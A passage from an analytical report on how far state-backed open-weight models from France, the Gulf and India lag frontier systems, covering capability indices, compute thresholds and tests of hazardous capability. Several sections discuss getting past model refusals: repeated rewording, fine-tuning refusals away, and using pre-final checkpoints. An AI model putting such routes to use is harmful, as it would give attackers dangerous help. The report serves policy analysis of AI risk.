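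The marks are still somewhat useful for deciding which models to test. A model that scores 15 points below Claude Opus 4 and has no special training in biology is unlikely to have crossed a threshold that Anthropic only suspected Opus 4 of reaching. A score above 143 is a reason to run biological tests, but is not enough alone to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Several Chinese open-weight models score above 143, including Kimi K2.5 at 148.2.

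### Thresholds from makers of state-backed models

Some makers of state-backed models have published their own frameworks. They include G42, an Abu Dhabi company that released K2 Think with the university MBZUAI, and Naver, a South Korean internet company. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also releases open-weight models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. That framework has "red lines" for intolerable risks and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings, much like Google DeepMind's.

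The available grades for such documents are low. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, including G42. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

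Risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is prepared to accept, is the part of the assessment that bears most directly on thresholds. All twelve companies, including G42, scored below 25 percent on it. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. They wanted pairs of measurable conditions instead, so that if a model reaches a certain result on a dangerous-capability test, the company must pause unless its safeguards also reach a certain result. Without a specified result for the capability test, an outsider cannot calculate how far a model is from the threshold.

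The same study found that most companies leave themselves discretion over important steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Several also measure the risk of a release relative to what competitors have already released. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models in particular, because if each developer is allowed to match the most dangerous model already available, one careless release permanently lowers the standard for everyone.

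The grades measure whether a company has written a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A low grade for G42 or Cohere therefore doesn't mean that its models are dangerous. On whether a senior executive is responsible for risk, G42 scored 25 percent, compared with a median of zero, because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail.

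Mistral has signed the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, and signatories with the most capable general-purpose models must give the EU's AI Office a framework. The office may therefore have a framework from Mistral even if the public cannot easily find its thresholds.

Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek promises in its December 2026 risk policy to run tests without server protections, and Z.AI staff helped write a framework for open-weight developers in general. Such a policy works as a danger threshold only if it states which test result would lead the company to withhold the weights.

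### Training compute as a substitute

Regulators who cannot measure a model's danger directly sometimes use training compute instead. Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. It is useful because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, outsiders can often estimate the amount, and nobody can raise or lower it by training for a test.

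The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission may also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer may contest the presumption for a model above it. OpenAI relies on compute thresholds of this kind in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, but not in its Preparedness Framework.

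Epoch AI's estimates show what the line separates:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 121.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 129.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | November 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 128.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | 139.9 |
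| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148.2 |

Mistral Large 2 is above the compute threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi K2.5 scores 19 points higher. Mistral used about 3.6 times as much compute as Moonshot. The compute estimates are uncertain. Kimi K2.5 would also be above the threshold if its true compute were 1.8 times Epoch's estimate, and DeepSeek V3.2 would be if its true compute were about 2.4 times the estimate.

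This is partly because Kimi K2.5 came out 14 months later, and developers learn to get more from each operation. But DeepSeek V3 came out only five weeks after the November version of Mistral Large 2 and scored slightly higher, within the margin of error, with less than a sixth of the compute.

A model's design also affects how much compute its training takes. Many Chinese open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them at a time. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to the parameters in use, so Epoch estimates only 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model. Training all 235 billion parameters on every piece of the same text would have taken about 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU's threshold.

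The step from DeepSeek V3 to R1 is harder still to detect with a compute rule. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason through problems before answering. That added about 6 percent to the compute and nearly 7 points to the ECI in less than a month.

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to include Kimi K2.5 would also include Meta's Llama 3-70B of April 2024, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 122.7. A regulator could still use a low threshold to decide which models to test, though it would have to test many weak ones. A compute figure cannot serve as K, because models trained with similar amounts of compute can be 25 points apart on general capability alone, leaving aside biology and cyber.

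OpenAI has since proposed another general measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to use it, together with other evaluations, to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, and training for such reasoning is what separates R1 from V3. Outsiders also cannot check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Anybody could measure the perplexity of a downloaded model, but to compare it with OpenAI's models they would need the same text and the same method.

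## France: Mistral

Former employees of Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris, and it has become France's national champion in AI. It publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others without releasing their weights. The main open models it released between late 2023 and mid-2025 came out about five to thirteen months after the first closed models of equal capability. Its newest major open model, Mistral Large 4, trails the leading Chinese open models as well as the leading closed models.

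### Public support and private money

The French state's contribution to Mistral is hard to estimate. The chips France bought for the Jean Zay supercomputer are not reserved for Mistral, and governments that buy Mistral's software are ordinary customers.

Mistral's largest recent funding came from an equity round led by a foreign investor and from borrowing. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral calls it the largest equity round completed by a European technology company. The company is also borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris, heise online's *Mistral AI* reports.

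It is unclear how much public money is in Mistral. The reports name only the lead investor and none of the lenders, so a French public body could be among the unnamed investors or lenders. Still, three billion euros is more than 60 times what France paid for Jean Zay's new chips. On this evidence, Mistral is state-backed mainly in the loose sense that governments promote it and buy from it. Its lag therefore shows what a well-funded private company in Europe has achieved, and is a poor measure of what French state support adds.

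### Which models anyone can download

Mistral has changed how much it releases for free several times. The table lists its main general models and what it made public for each.

| Model | Release | What Mistral made available |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Interface only |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Weights, unrestricted |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024, new version in November | Weights, non-commercial use only |
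| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No public weights |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | Weights, unrestricted |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2026 | Weights, modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Weights, but hosting the model for others requires a commercial licence |

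Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard licences that let people use, change and sell what they download. Large 4 has a modified MIT licence. A company may train the model further and use it commercially, but it needs a separate agreement with Mistral before offering the model as a service to others.

The ban on commercial use of Large 2 limited how many businesses adopted the model, but it doesn't affect the danger, because a licence won't deter somebody planning an attack. Large 2 is therefore as open as Mixtral 8x22B for the purpose of measuring how far models are from danger thresholds.

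Medium 3 is different because Mistral never released its weights publicly. Customers can pay to run it on their own machines (Willison, 2025, *7th May 2025*), but Mistral chooses those customers and knows who they are.

Mistral's closed models were not much better than its open ones. The closed Mistral Large has an ECI of 121.1 in Epoch AI's data, and the open Mixtral 8x22B, released 51 days later, has 121.2. In mid-2025, the closed Medium 3 scored 135.4 and the open Magistral Small scored 133.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch has no score for Magistral Medium, the larger reasoning model that Mistral offered only through its API.

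In December 2025 Mistral resumed publishing the weights of its largest models, with fewer restrictions than it put on Large 2. In the same period Alibaba became less open, withholding the weights of its newest flagship.

### The lag up to mid-2025

Mixtral 8x22B shows how to calculate a model's time lag and score gap from the frontier. Mistral released it on 17 April 2024, and it scored 121.2. The first closed model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 126.0 and came out on 14 March 2023, so the time lag was 400 days, or 13.1 months. The best model available on 17 April 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 127.8, so the score gap was 6.6 points.

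The next table gives the results for this model and four other open releases. The fifth column shows the lag recalculated with Mistral's model at the top and bottom of its uncertainty interval, while the closed models stay at their central estimates.

| Model | ECI (interval) | First closed model at that level | Time lag (months) | Lag across the interval (months) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
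| Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 117.7 (114.6–121.4) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | 121.2 (114.2–125.2) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 127.6 (125.3–132.5) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 5.3 | 0–16 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Large 2, November 2024 | 128.9 (125.4–133.5) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6.2 | 2–20 | 7.8 |
| Magistral Small, June 2025 | 133.2 (128.9–137.8) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8.9 | 6–12 | 15.0 |

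The lags for Large 2 are very uncertain because several closed models had almost the same score. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the July version of Large 2 by less than 0.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released that April, also scored 127.6, and counting from it instead cuts the lag from 5.3 months to 3.5. The interval for Large 2's score runs from below the first GPT-4, which was then 16 months old, to above every closed model then available. The lag for Mixtral 8x22B is more certain, because GPT-4 is the first closed model above it wherever its true score lies in its interval. However, Epoch has no scores for OpenAI's models from 2022, and one of them might have matched the bottom of that interval.

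Magistral Small lagged the frontier by nine months, compared with thirteen for Mixtral 8x22B, but its score gap was more than twice as large because the frontier was advancing faster. In the year after GPT-4, up to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the frontier rose by less than two points, so a model could be a year late and still score only slightly lower. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it rose by more than 11 points as OpenAI went from o1-mini to o3-pro.

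Mistral also fell behind other open models in those months. When Mixtral 8x22B came out, it had the highest ECI of the open-weight models that Epoch scored, but Meta's Llama 3-70B overtook it the next day. Large 2 was about 1.5 points below the best open model in July 2024 and half a point below in November, which is practically level. Magistral Small was nine points below the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. It roughly matched DeepSeek V3, which had come out five and a half months before Magistral Small.

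This overstates the decline somewhat, because Magistral Small is a small model and R1 is a very large one. Medium 3 is a fairer test of what Mistral could do at the time. It was 7.8 months behind o1-preview and 11.8 points below OpenAI's o3, so Mistral's stronger products were also well behind the frontier. At launch, Mistral claimed that Medium 3 was "resoundingly better" than open flagships such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch scores it two points above Maverick, with wide and overlapping intervals, but four points below Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released eight days earlier.

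### Large 3 and the models of 2026

In the same announcement, in May 2025, Mistral hinted at "something 'large' over the next few weeks". It released Large 3 almost seven months later, on 2 December, according to *Mistral Large 3.0*, an entry in Mistral AI's public register of models. Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* states that the company trained the model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, so its capabilities do not come from another developer's base model.

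Epoch's May 2026 data has no score for Large 3 or any later Mistral model, so the nearest substitute is a comparison with two DeepSeek models. heise online's *Mistral 3* reports that Large 3 did better than DeepSeek V3.1 on various benchmarks. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Large 3 had 1,418 points and DeepSeek V3.2 had 1,423. If those points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer V3.2 about 50.7 percent of the time, so the two are practically tied.

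DeepSeek V3.1 has an ECI of 138.9 and V3.2 has 146.5. If Large 3 lies between them, it was 7.6 to 11.5 months behind the first closed model at its level and 7 to 15 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model that week. Large 3 is probably closer to V3.1, because LM Arena measures which answers voters prefer rather than the ability to solve hard problems. V3.2's ECI also includes results from a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, whereas Mistral presented Large 3 as a model tuned to follow instructions.

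Mistral brought reasoning into its general open models with Small 4 in March 2026. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to combine reasoning, images and coding, which had been separate products. According to heise online, Mistral aims the later Medium 3.5 at customers who care more about keeping data in Europe, low prices and running the model themselves than about the highest benchmark scores. A company can do good business with such customers while several months behind the frontier, so Mistral's lag may partly reflect its choice of customers.

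Large 4 is the biggest model Mistral has released. It has about a trillion parameters in 128 experts. At each step it uses four of those experts plus one shared expert, about 52 billion parameters in all. It handles text and images, and Mistral claims it covers more than 160 languages. Every example in its documentation uses eight graphics processors, which a small company could afford but most individuals could not.

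Mistral released a preview of the model through its API on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on Hugging Face on 29 October. During those 23 days, it could still have corrected or withdrawn the model. The open release's lag behind the frontier runs to 29 October.

According to Mistral, Large 4 scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but lower than Chinese open models. Large 4 has 26 points on version 5.0 of the index, but its gap to the leaders can't be calculated without their scores on the same version.

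The ranking gives a rough lower limit on Large 4's capability. If Large 4 beats every other Western open-weight model, it beats OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has an ECI of 140.8 (interval 135.3 to 148.0). The two indexes do not rank all models alike, but Large 4 is probably above 140 on Epoch's scale. The first closed model to pass gpt-oss-120b's score was OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. The lag is therefore at most about 22 months, and probably much less.

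### Tests of hazardous capability

The older models look fairly safe based on their general scores. Mixtral 8x22B scores 22 points below Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out serious help with CBRN weapons. Large 2 scores about 15 points below Opus 4, and Magistral Small about 10. But the range for Large 3, from 139 to 146, includes Opus 4's score of 143, and Large 4 is presumably stronger. General scores don't give much reassurance about these two models, so tests of dangerous skills matter more.

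One such test covers an older model, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small from January 2025. *AVID 2025 R0031* (Raj, 2025), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the model answered 77.6 percent of WMDP questions correctly. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help somebody make weapons or attack computers. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent.

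The entry does not specify which part of WMDP was used, but the standard error of 1.2 points implies roughly 1,200 questions. That fits the biology part, which has 1,273 questions, much better than the parts on cyberattacks (1,987) or chemistry (408). If the score is for biology, even a small Mistral model could answer many relevant biology questions correctly by early 2025. This falls well short of showing that it could help a novice in a laboratory, where people have struggled to turn models' good answers into finished work.

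The other results concern how readily Mistral's models comply with harmful requests. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) found two models that handle images as well as text, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, 40 times more likely to produce CBRN content than GPT-4o and a Claude model. Enkrypt AI sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming results. The ratio alone also doesn't show how often the Pixtral models complied, which would be 4 percent of the time if the comparison models complied 0.1 percent of the time, but 80 percent if they complied 2 percent of the time.

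More importantly, how readily a model answers doesn't show how much it knows. Enkrypt AI's result is evidence that Mistral had trained these models to refuse less than its American competitors had trained theirs, but not that the models are closer to a threshold that depends on how much real help a model can give.

The same problem affects Mistral's claim that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate measured for an open model. All the test results come from Mistral itself, as news.at points out. Even if the figure is right, a user who keeps rewording a request may get through. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 percent chance of succeeding, a user would have about a 50 percent chance of getting an answer within 20 attempts. Nobody counts the attempts on a downloaded copy, and a more determined user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

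Mistral also acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. It gives a specialised variant to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. The acknowledgement is worth taking seriously because a developer has little reason to exaggerate this risk. But many coding models could make some attacks easier, and OpenAI's High level for cyber requires much more. A refusal rate doesn't measure whether Large 4 reaches that level.

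European regulators may learn more about Large 4. The AI Act exempts developers of freely licensed models from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk, and Mistral does not state in its documents whether it classifies Large 4 as posing such a risk. Mistral says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing the cyber capabilities of open and closed models. Results for Large 4 with its refusals removed would be the most useful, since an attacker would run that version.

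## The Gulf: Falcon, K2 Think, ALLaM and Fanar

Gulf governments own or founded the institutions that make the region's best-known open models, so these models are more clearly state-backed than Mistral's. The United Arab Emirates has two main families, Falcon and K2. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes Falcon. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the same government founded, makes the K2 models, some of them with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras.

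The table lists the main Emirati releases. The compute figures are rough estimates that assume six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Licence | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | 3 × 10²² | Apache 2.0 | None |
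| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | TII's own, with limits on hosting | None |
| Falcon-H1-34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | TII's own, permissive | None |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | – | Apache 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | – | Apache 2.0 | K2-V2 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 375 billion, 23 billion at a time | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Apache 2.0 | None |

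### Falcon in 2023

Falcon-40B has an ECI of about 103.5. GPT-4, released ten weeks earlier, has 126.0, about 22 points higher. At the frontier's pace since late 2024, that gap is equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress. The time lag between the first model to reach 103.5 and Falcon-40B is harder to calculate, because the first may have been a 2022 OpenAI model that Epoch has not scored. Counting from GPT-4's release gives a minimum lag of 2.4 months, which is almost certainly too short.

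Falcon 180B followed in September 2023 and topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models with an average score of 68.7, just ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B at 67.4. The ranking excluded closed models such as GPT-4, which scored 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was part of the ranking. Falcon 180B scored about 70 percent, about the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

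TII had also used much less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, between five and six times as much as Falcon 180B and almost 90 times as much as Falcon-40B. Few organisations were then willing to train models of Falcon's size and give them away, so a developer could have the leading open model with a fraction of OpenAI's computing power.

### The move to smaller models

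TII then stopped making its models bigger. Falcon 2, in 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3 had 10 billion. The Falcon-H1 family of May 2025 ranges from 0.5 billion to 34 billion. Its models combine the usual transformer design with a state-space model, a mechanism that needs less memory for long texts. In January 2026 TII added a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version.

Falcon-H1-34B has less than a fifth as many parameters as Falcon 180B but took about as much compute to train, because TII trained it on 18 trillion tokens instead of 3.5 trillion. The smaller model does cost less to run. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, its weights alone need 68 gigabytes of memory, compared with 360 for Falcon 180B.

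TII claimed that Falcon-H1-34B matched open models twice its size, such as Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Those models came out in September and December 2024, and DeepSeek had released R1 by the time Falcon-H1 came out. So even if the claim is right, Falcon-H1 was some months behind the best open models and further behind the closed ones.

G42's subsidiary Inception built Jais with MBZUAI and Cerebras to improve on the Arabic of existing models, not to compete with the frontier in English, mathematics or coding. They trained the first version on fewer than 400 billion tokens. Later versions have up to 70 billion parameters.

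### K2 Think and its claims of parity

When MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think in September 2025, they said it rivalled reasoning models more than 20 times its size. They were comparing it with DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics. The developers had trained Qwen 2.5 further on worked examples of reasoning, then on problems whose answers software can check. When the system was given a problem, a second model drafted a plan, K2 Think produced three answers, and a model picked the best one.

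Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published a critique with several objections:

- At least 87 of the 173 problems in one of the mathematics tests were also in K2 Think's training data. That test supplied 173 of the 263 questions behind the headline average, so the leak affected a third of the total.
- The developers compared K2 Think with its helpers, choosing the best of three answers, against single answers from other models.
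- They used weaker settings or older versions for some of the rivals. For example, they ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at medium instead of high reasoning effort.

When the ETH researchers ran K2 Think on recent mathematics competitions, it did worse than several open models of similar or smaller size. The objection about training on test questions is the most damaging, because a model can answer a question it has seen in training without being able to solve new ones. Using helpers is legitimate if the rivals get them too. Given the critique, K2 Think is still a decent small model for mathematics, but the claim that it matches a model 20 times larger does not hold up.

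For the second version, the developers replaced the Chinese base model with MBZUAI's own K2-V2. *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, calls the result the first "fully sovereign" reasoning model. The developers also say they removed benchmark questions from the training data, which answers the main criticism of the first version. Some of the added science questions came from Nemotron, a dataset from the American company Nvidia, so "fully sovereign" is a slight exaggeration.

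### How far behind K2 Think V2 was

In a comparison from spring 2026, K2 Think V2 scored 24 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the leading model scored 57. Artificial Analysis' own page, *K2 Think V2*, gives the model 11, with a median of 8 for open models of similar size. The model had not changed, so the lower score probably comes from a later, harder version of the index. Subtracting 11 from 57 would therefore give the wrong gap between K2 Think V2 and the leading model.

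K2 Think V2's score of 24 is consistent with version 4.0 of the index, which was current when the model came out. When that version launched in January, GPT-5.2 led with 51 points and the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-4.7, had 42, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. K2 Think V2 was therefore about 27 points behind the best closed model and 18 behind the best open one at release.

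These scores also imply that K2 Think V2 almost certainly lags closed models by at least nine months. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, has a higher ECI than GLM-4.7 (147.3 to 144.6), so it is very unlikely to score more than 18 points below GLM-4.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, where K2 Think V2 sits. The smaller o3-mini, released in January 2025, is only three ECI points below GLM-4.7. It probably also beats K2 Think V2, which would make the lag about a year or more.

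### K2 Horizon

On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis gave the largest 47 points, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

GLM-5.2 had about 53 points on the index in August, judging by the scores that Willison (2026) quotes, so K2 Horizon was some six points below it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had matched GLM-5.2's level on 5 March, so K2 Horizon's time lag is at least six months. The lag may be slightly longer, at 6.4 months, if counted from the 19 February release of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was five points below GLM-5.2 in June, which puts it about level with K2 Horizon. The score gap on release day was at least 15 points, because Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 62 and two Claude models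 were ahead of it.

Six months is a large improvement on K2 Think V2, though the index probably overstates K2 Horizon's overall ability a little. According to the technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), MBZUAI's K2 Team began training the largest model on records of AI agents at work well before the final stage of training. The team then used reinforcement learning to make five specialist copies, including one for office-type knowledge work and one for using software tools, and merged their weights into a single model. Office work and command-line tasks counted most in version 4.1 of the index, while hard science, where the model is weaker, counted less. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, it scores 8.6 percent, compared with 20.9 for GLM-5.2 and 22.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

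The developers again claim parity with larger models, this time with better evidence. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* states that the model matches or beats open models up to 2.6 times its size on agent tasks. K2 Horizon does beat the largest of these, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, on most of the tests listed. But GLM-5.2, about twice the size of K2 Horizon, scores higher on 14 of the 17 tests for which the table gives both scores. Size is also a poor measure of capability by now, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a fourteenth the size of K2 Horizon, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August.

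By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* listed the model's score as 31, down from before, presumably because the index had changed versions again. The median for large open models was 18. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on version 5.0 of the index. If the 31 comes from the same version, the Emirati university has overtaken Mistral, Europe's best-funded AI company, with a model less than half the size.

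MBZUAI also promised more openness than most developers offer. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) announced weights, code and training data for all six models. Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) pointed out that the data were still missing a day later. By November the K2 Team had listed 21.6 terabytes of data, the training code and 380 intermediate versions of the models. Outsiders can now search the pre-training text for benchmark questions, a check that would have settled part of the dispute over K2 Think much sooner.

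### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM began at the government's data and AI authority and now belongs to Humain, a company owned by the state's investment fund. Its developers built several early versions on Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. They later trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on about 5 trillion tokens and published its weights under Apache 2.0. Most Saudis who use ALLaM use the 34-billion-parameter version behind the Humain Chat app, and its weights are not public.

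Fanar comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of a university under the state-backed Qatar Foundation. The open 9-billion-parameter version is built on Google's Gemma 2, and a later 27-billion-parameter version is built on Gemma 3. Most of Fanar's general ability was therefore already available to anyone who downloaded Gemma.

The developers of ALLaM and Fanar emphasise Arabic, including dialects and local culture, and the models' results on Arabic tests cannot be used to estimate how far they lag behind the frontier. Their size and training suggest that the lag is long. Training the open ALLaM took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as Falcon-40B in 2023 and a tenth as much as K2 Horizon's largest model.

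### What Gulf computing power is for

The region's large data centres mainly serve foreign companies. In 2025 G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. It is part of the US-UAE campus near Abu Dhabi, which is planned to reach five gigawatts (Combs, 2026, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*). In Saudi Arabia, Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI.

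National models need very little of this. The K2 Team trained on Nvidia H200 chips, which draw 700 watts each and can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, and cooling and other equipment doubled the power, the main training of K2 Horizon's largest model would have used about 2.4 gigawatt-hours. The finished campus could supply that in half an hour at full power, and the first 200-megawatt stage of Stargate UAE could supply it in 12 hours. Experiments, failed runs and generating synthetic training text would add to the total, but the first stage could supply ten times as much energy in five days.

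The early models did not depend on Gulf data centres. TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and Jais was trained on a Cerebras supercomputer in California that G42 had paid for. The K2 Team gives no location for its cluster, which it shares with other users.

Gulf governments could therefore train much larger open models than they have so far, if they reserved enough chips for training and the United States kept licensing chip exports. The largest K2 Horizon model took less compute to train than Falcon 180B did three years earlier. Its lag behind the frontier reflects a choice about spending as well as the developers' skill, and spending more could shorten it quickly.

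### Tests of hazardous capability

The K2 Team tested K2 Horizon's safety at some length but left out the capabilities that matter most for danger thresholds. It called help with CBRN weapons "out of scope". The tests included 200 harmful requests about Emirati institutions and public figures, and the largest model refused 99.5 percent of them.

The other tests mostly measure whether a model is willing to help with harmful requests. In ordinary chat, the largest model scored 97.6 percent on refusing plainly harmful requests, but only 76 percent on a test of requests for help with cyberattacks. It did worse as an agent with access to files, a browser and a command line, giving usable help or going further in about 42 percent of 254 malicious tasks, compared with 28 percent for GLM-5.2. The K2 Team concludes that the model is better at recognising the vocabulary of an attack than a harmful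 action, and advises against letting it work unattended.

Those failures show that K2 Horizon will do harmful things within its ability, but not whether that ability comes near OpenAI's High level, because many of the tasks are much easier than attacking a well-protected target. Refusals also offer less protection than in most open releases, because the 380 published versions include some from before the final stages of training. A user who wants fewer refusals may be able to use one of those instead of removing refusals from the final version.

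K2 Horizon's distance from the danger thresholds is therefore unknown. Falcon-40B's general score was reassuring enough because it was 40 ECI points below Claude Opus 4. But K2 Horizon is roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind judged to be below its critical level for CBRN weapons but released with precautions. G42 has published its own thresholds, but there is no biological test result to compare with them.

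## India: Sarvam and BharatGen

The Indian government supports its national models mainly by paying for computing power. The two best-known recipients are Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a research consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. When Sarvam published the weights of its largest open model in March 2026, the model was about a year and a half behind closed models, and possibly more.

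### Subsidised chips and a promise of openness

The money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion), according to The Indian Express' *Sarvam releases open-weight models debuted at AI Summit* (2026). By the end of April 2025 the mission had received 506 proposals for foundation models, according to NeGD (2025), a government agency for digital services. That month the mission chose Sarvam to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for public services.

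Sarvam's award gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or about $11 million (Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*). Accounts of the terms conflict. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, says in Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the IndiaAI Mission gave about 20 start-ups a 40 percent discount and paid the subsidy to cloud providers. An unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* claims that all computing for foundation models is free.

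The figures fit Kumar's version better. The award comes to about 18 million chip-hours, so the subsidy is roughly 62 US cents per chip-hour. If that was 40 percent of the price, the full price was about $1.56, which is plausible for an H100. A full price of 62 cents would be remarkably low.

In return, the language models that the mission sponsors are to be publicly available, as its head, Abhishek Singh, has confirmed. Outlook Business reports that Sarvam agreed to permissive licences after public pressure from industry figures. The Indian Express notes that some observers have asked whether a model can be "sovereign" if anyone in the world can modify and redistribute it. Open weights secure India's own access to the model but don't let it control who else uses it.

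### From Sarvam-M to Sarvam 105B

Sarvam built its earlier model, Sarvam-M, on Mistral Small. It then trained two mixture-of-experts models from scratch in Indian data centres and published both under Apache 2.0 on 6 March 2026. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). The compute figures are rough estimates, made the same way as those for the Gulf models.

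| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
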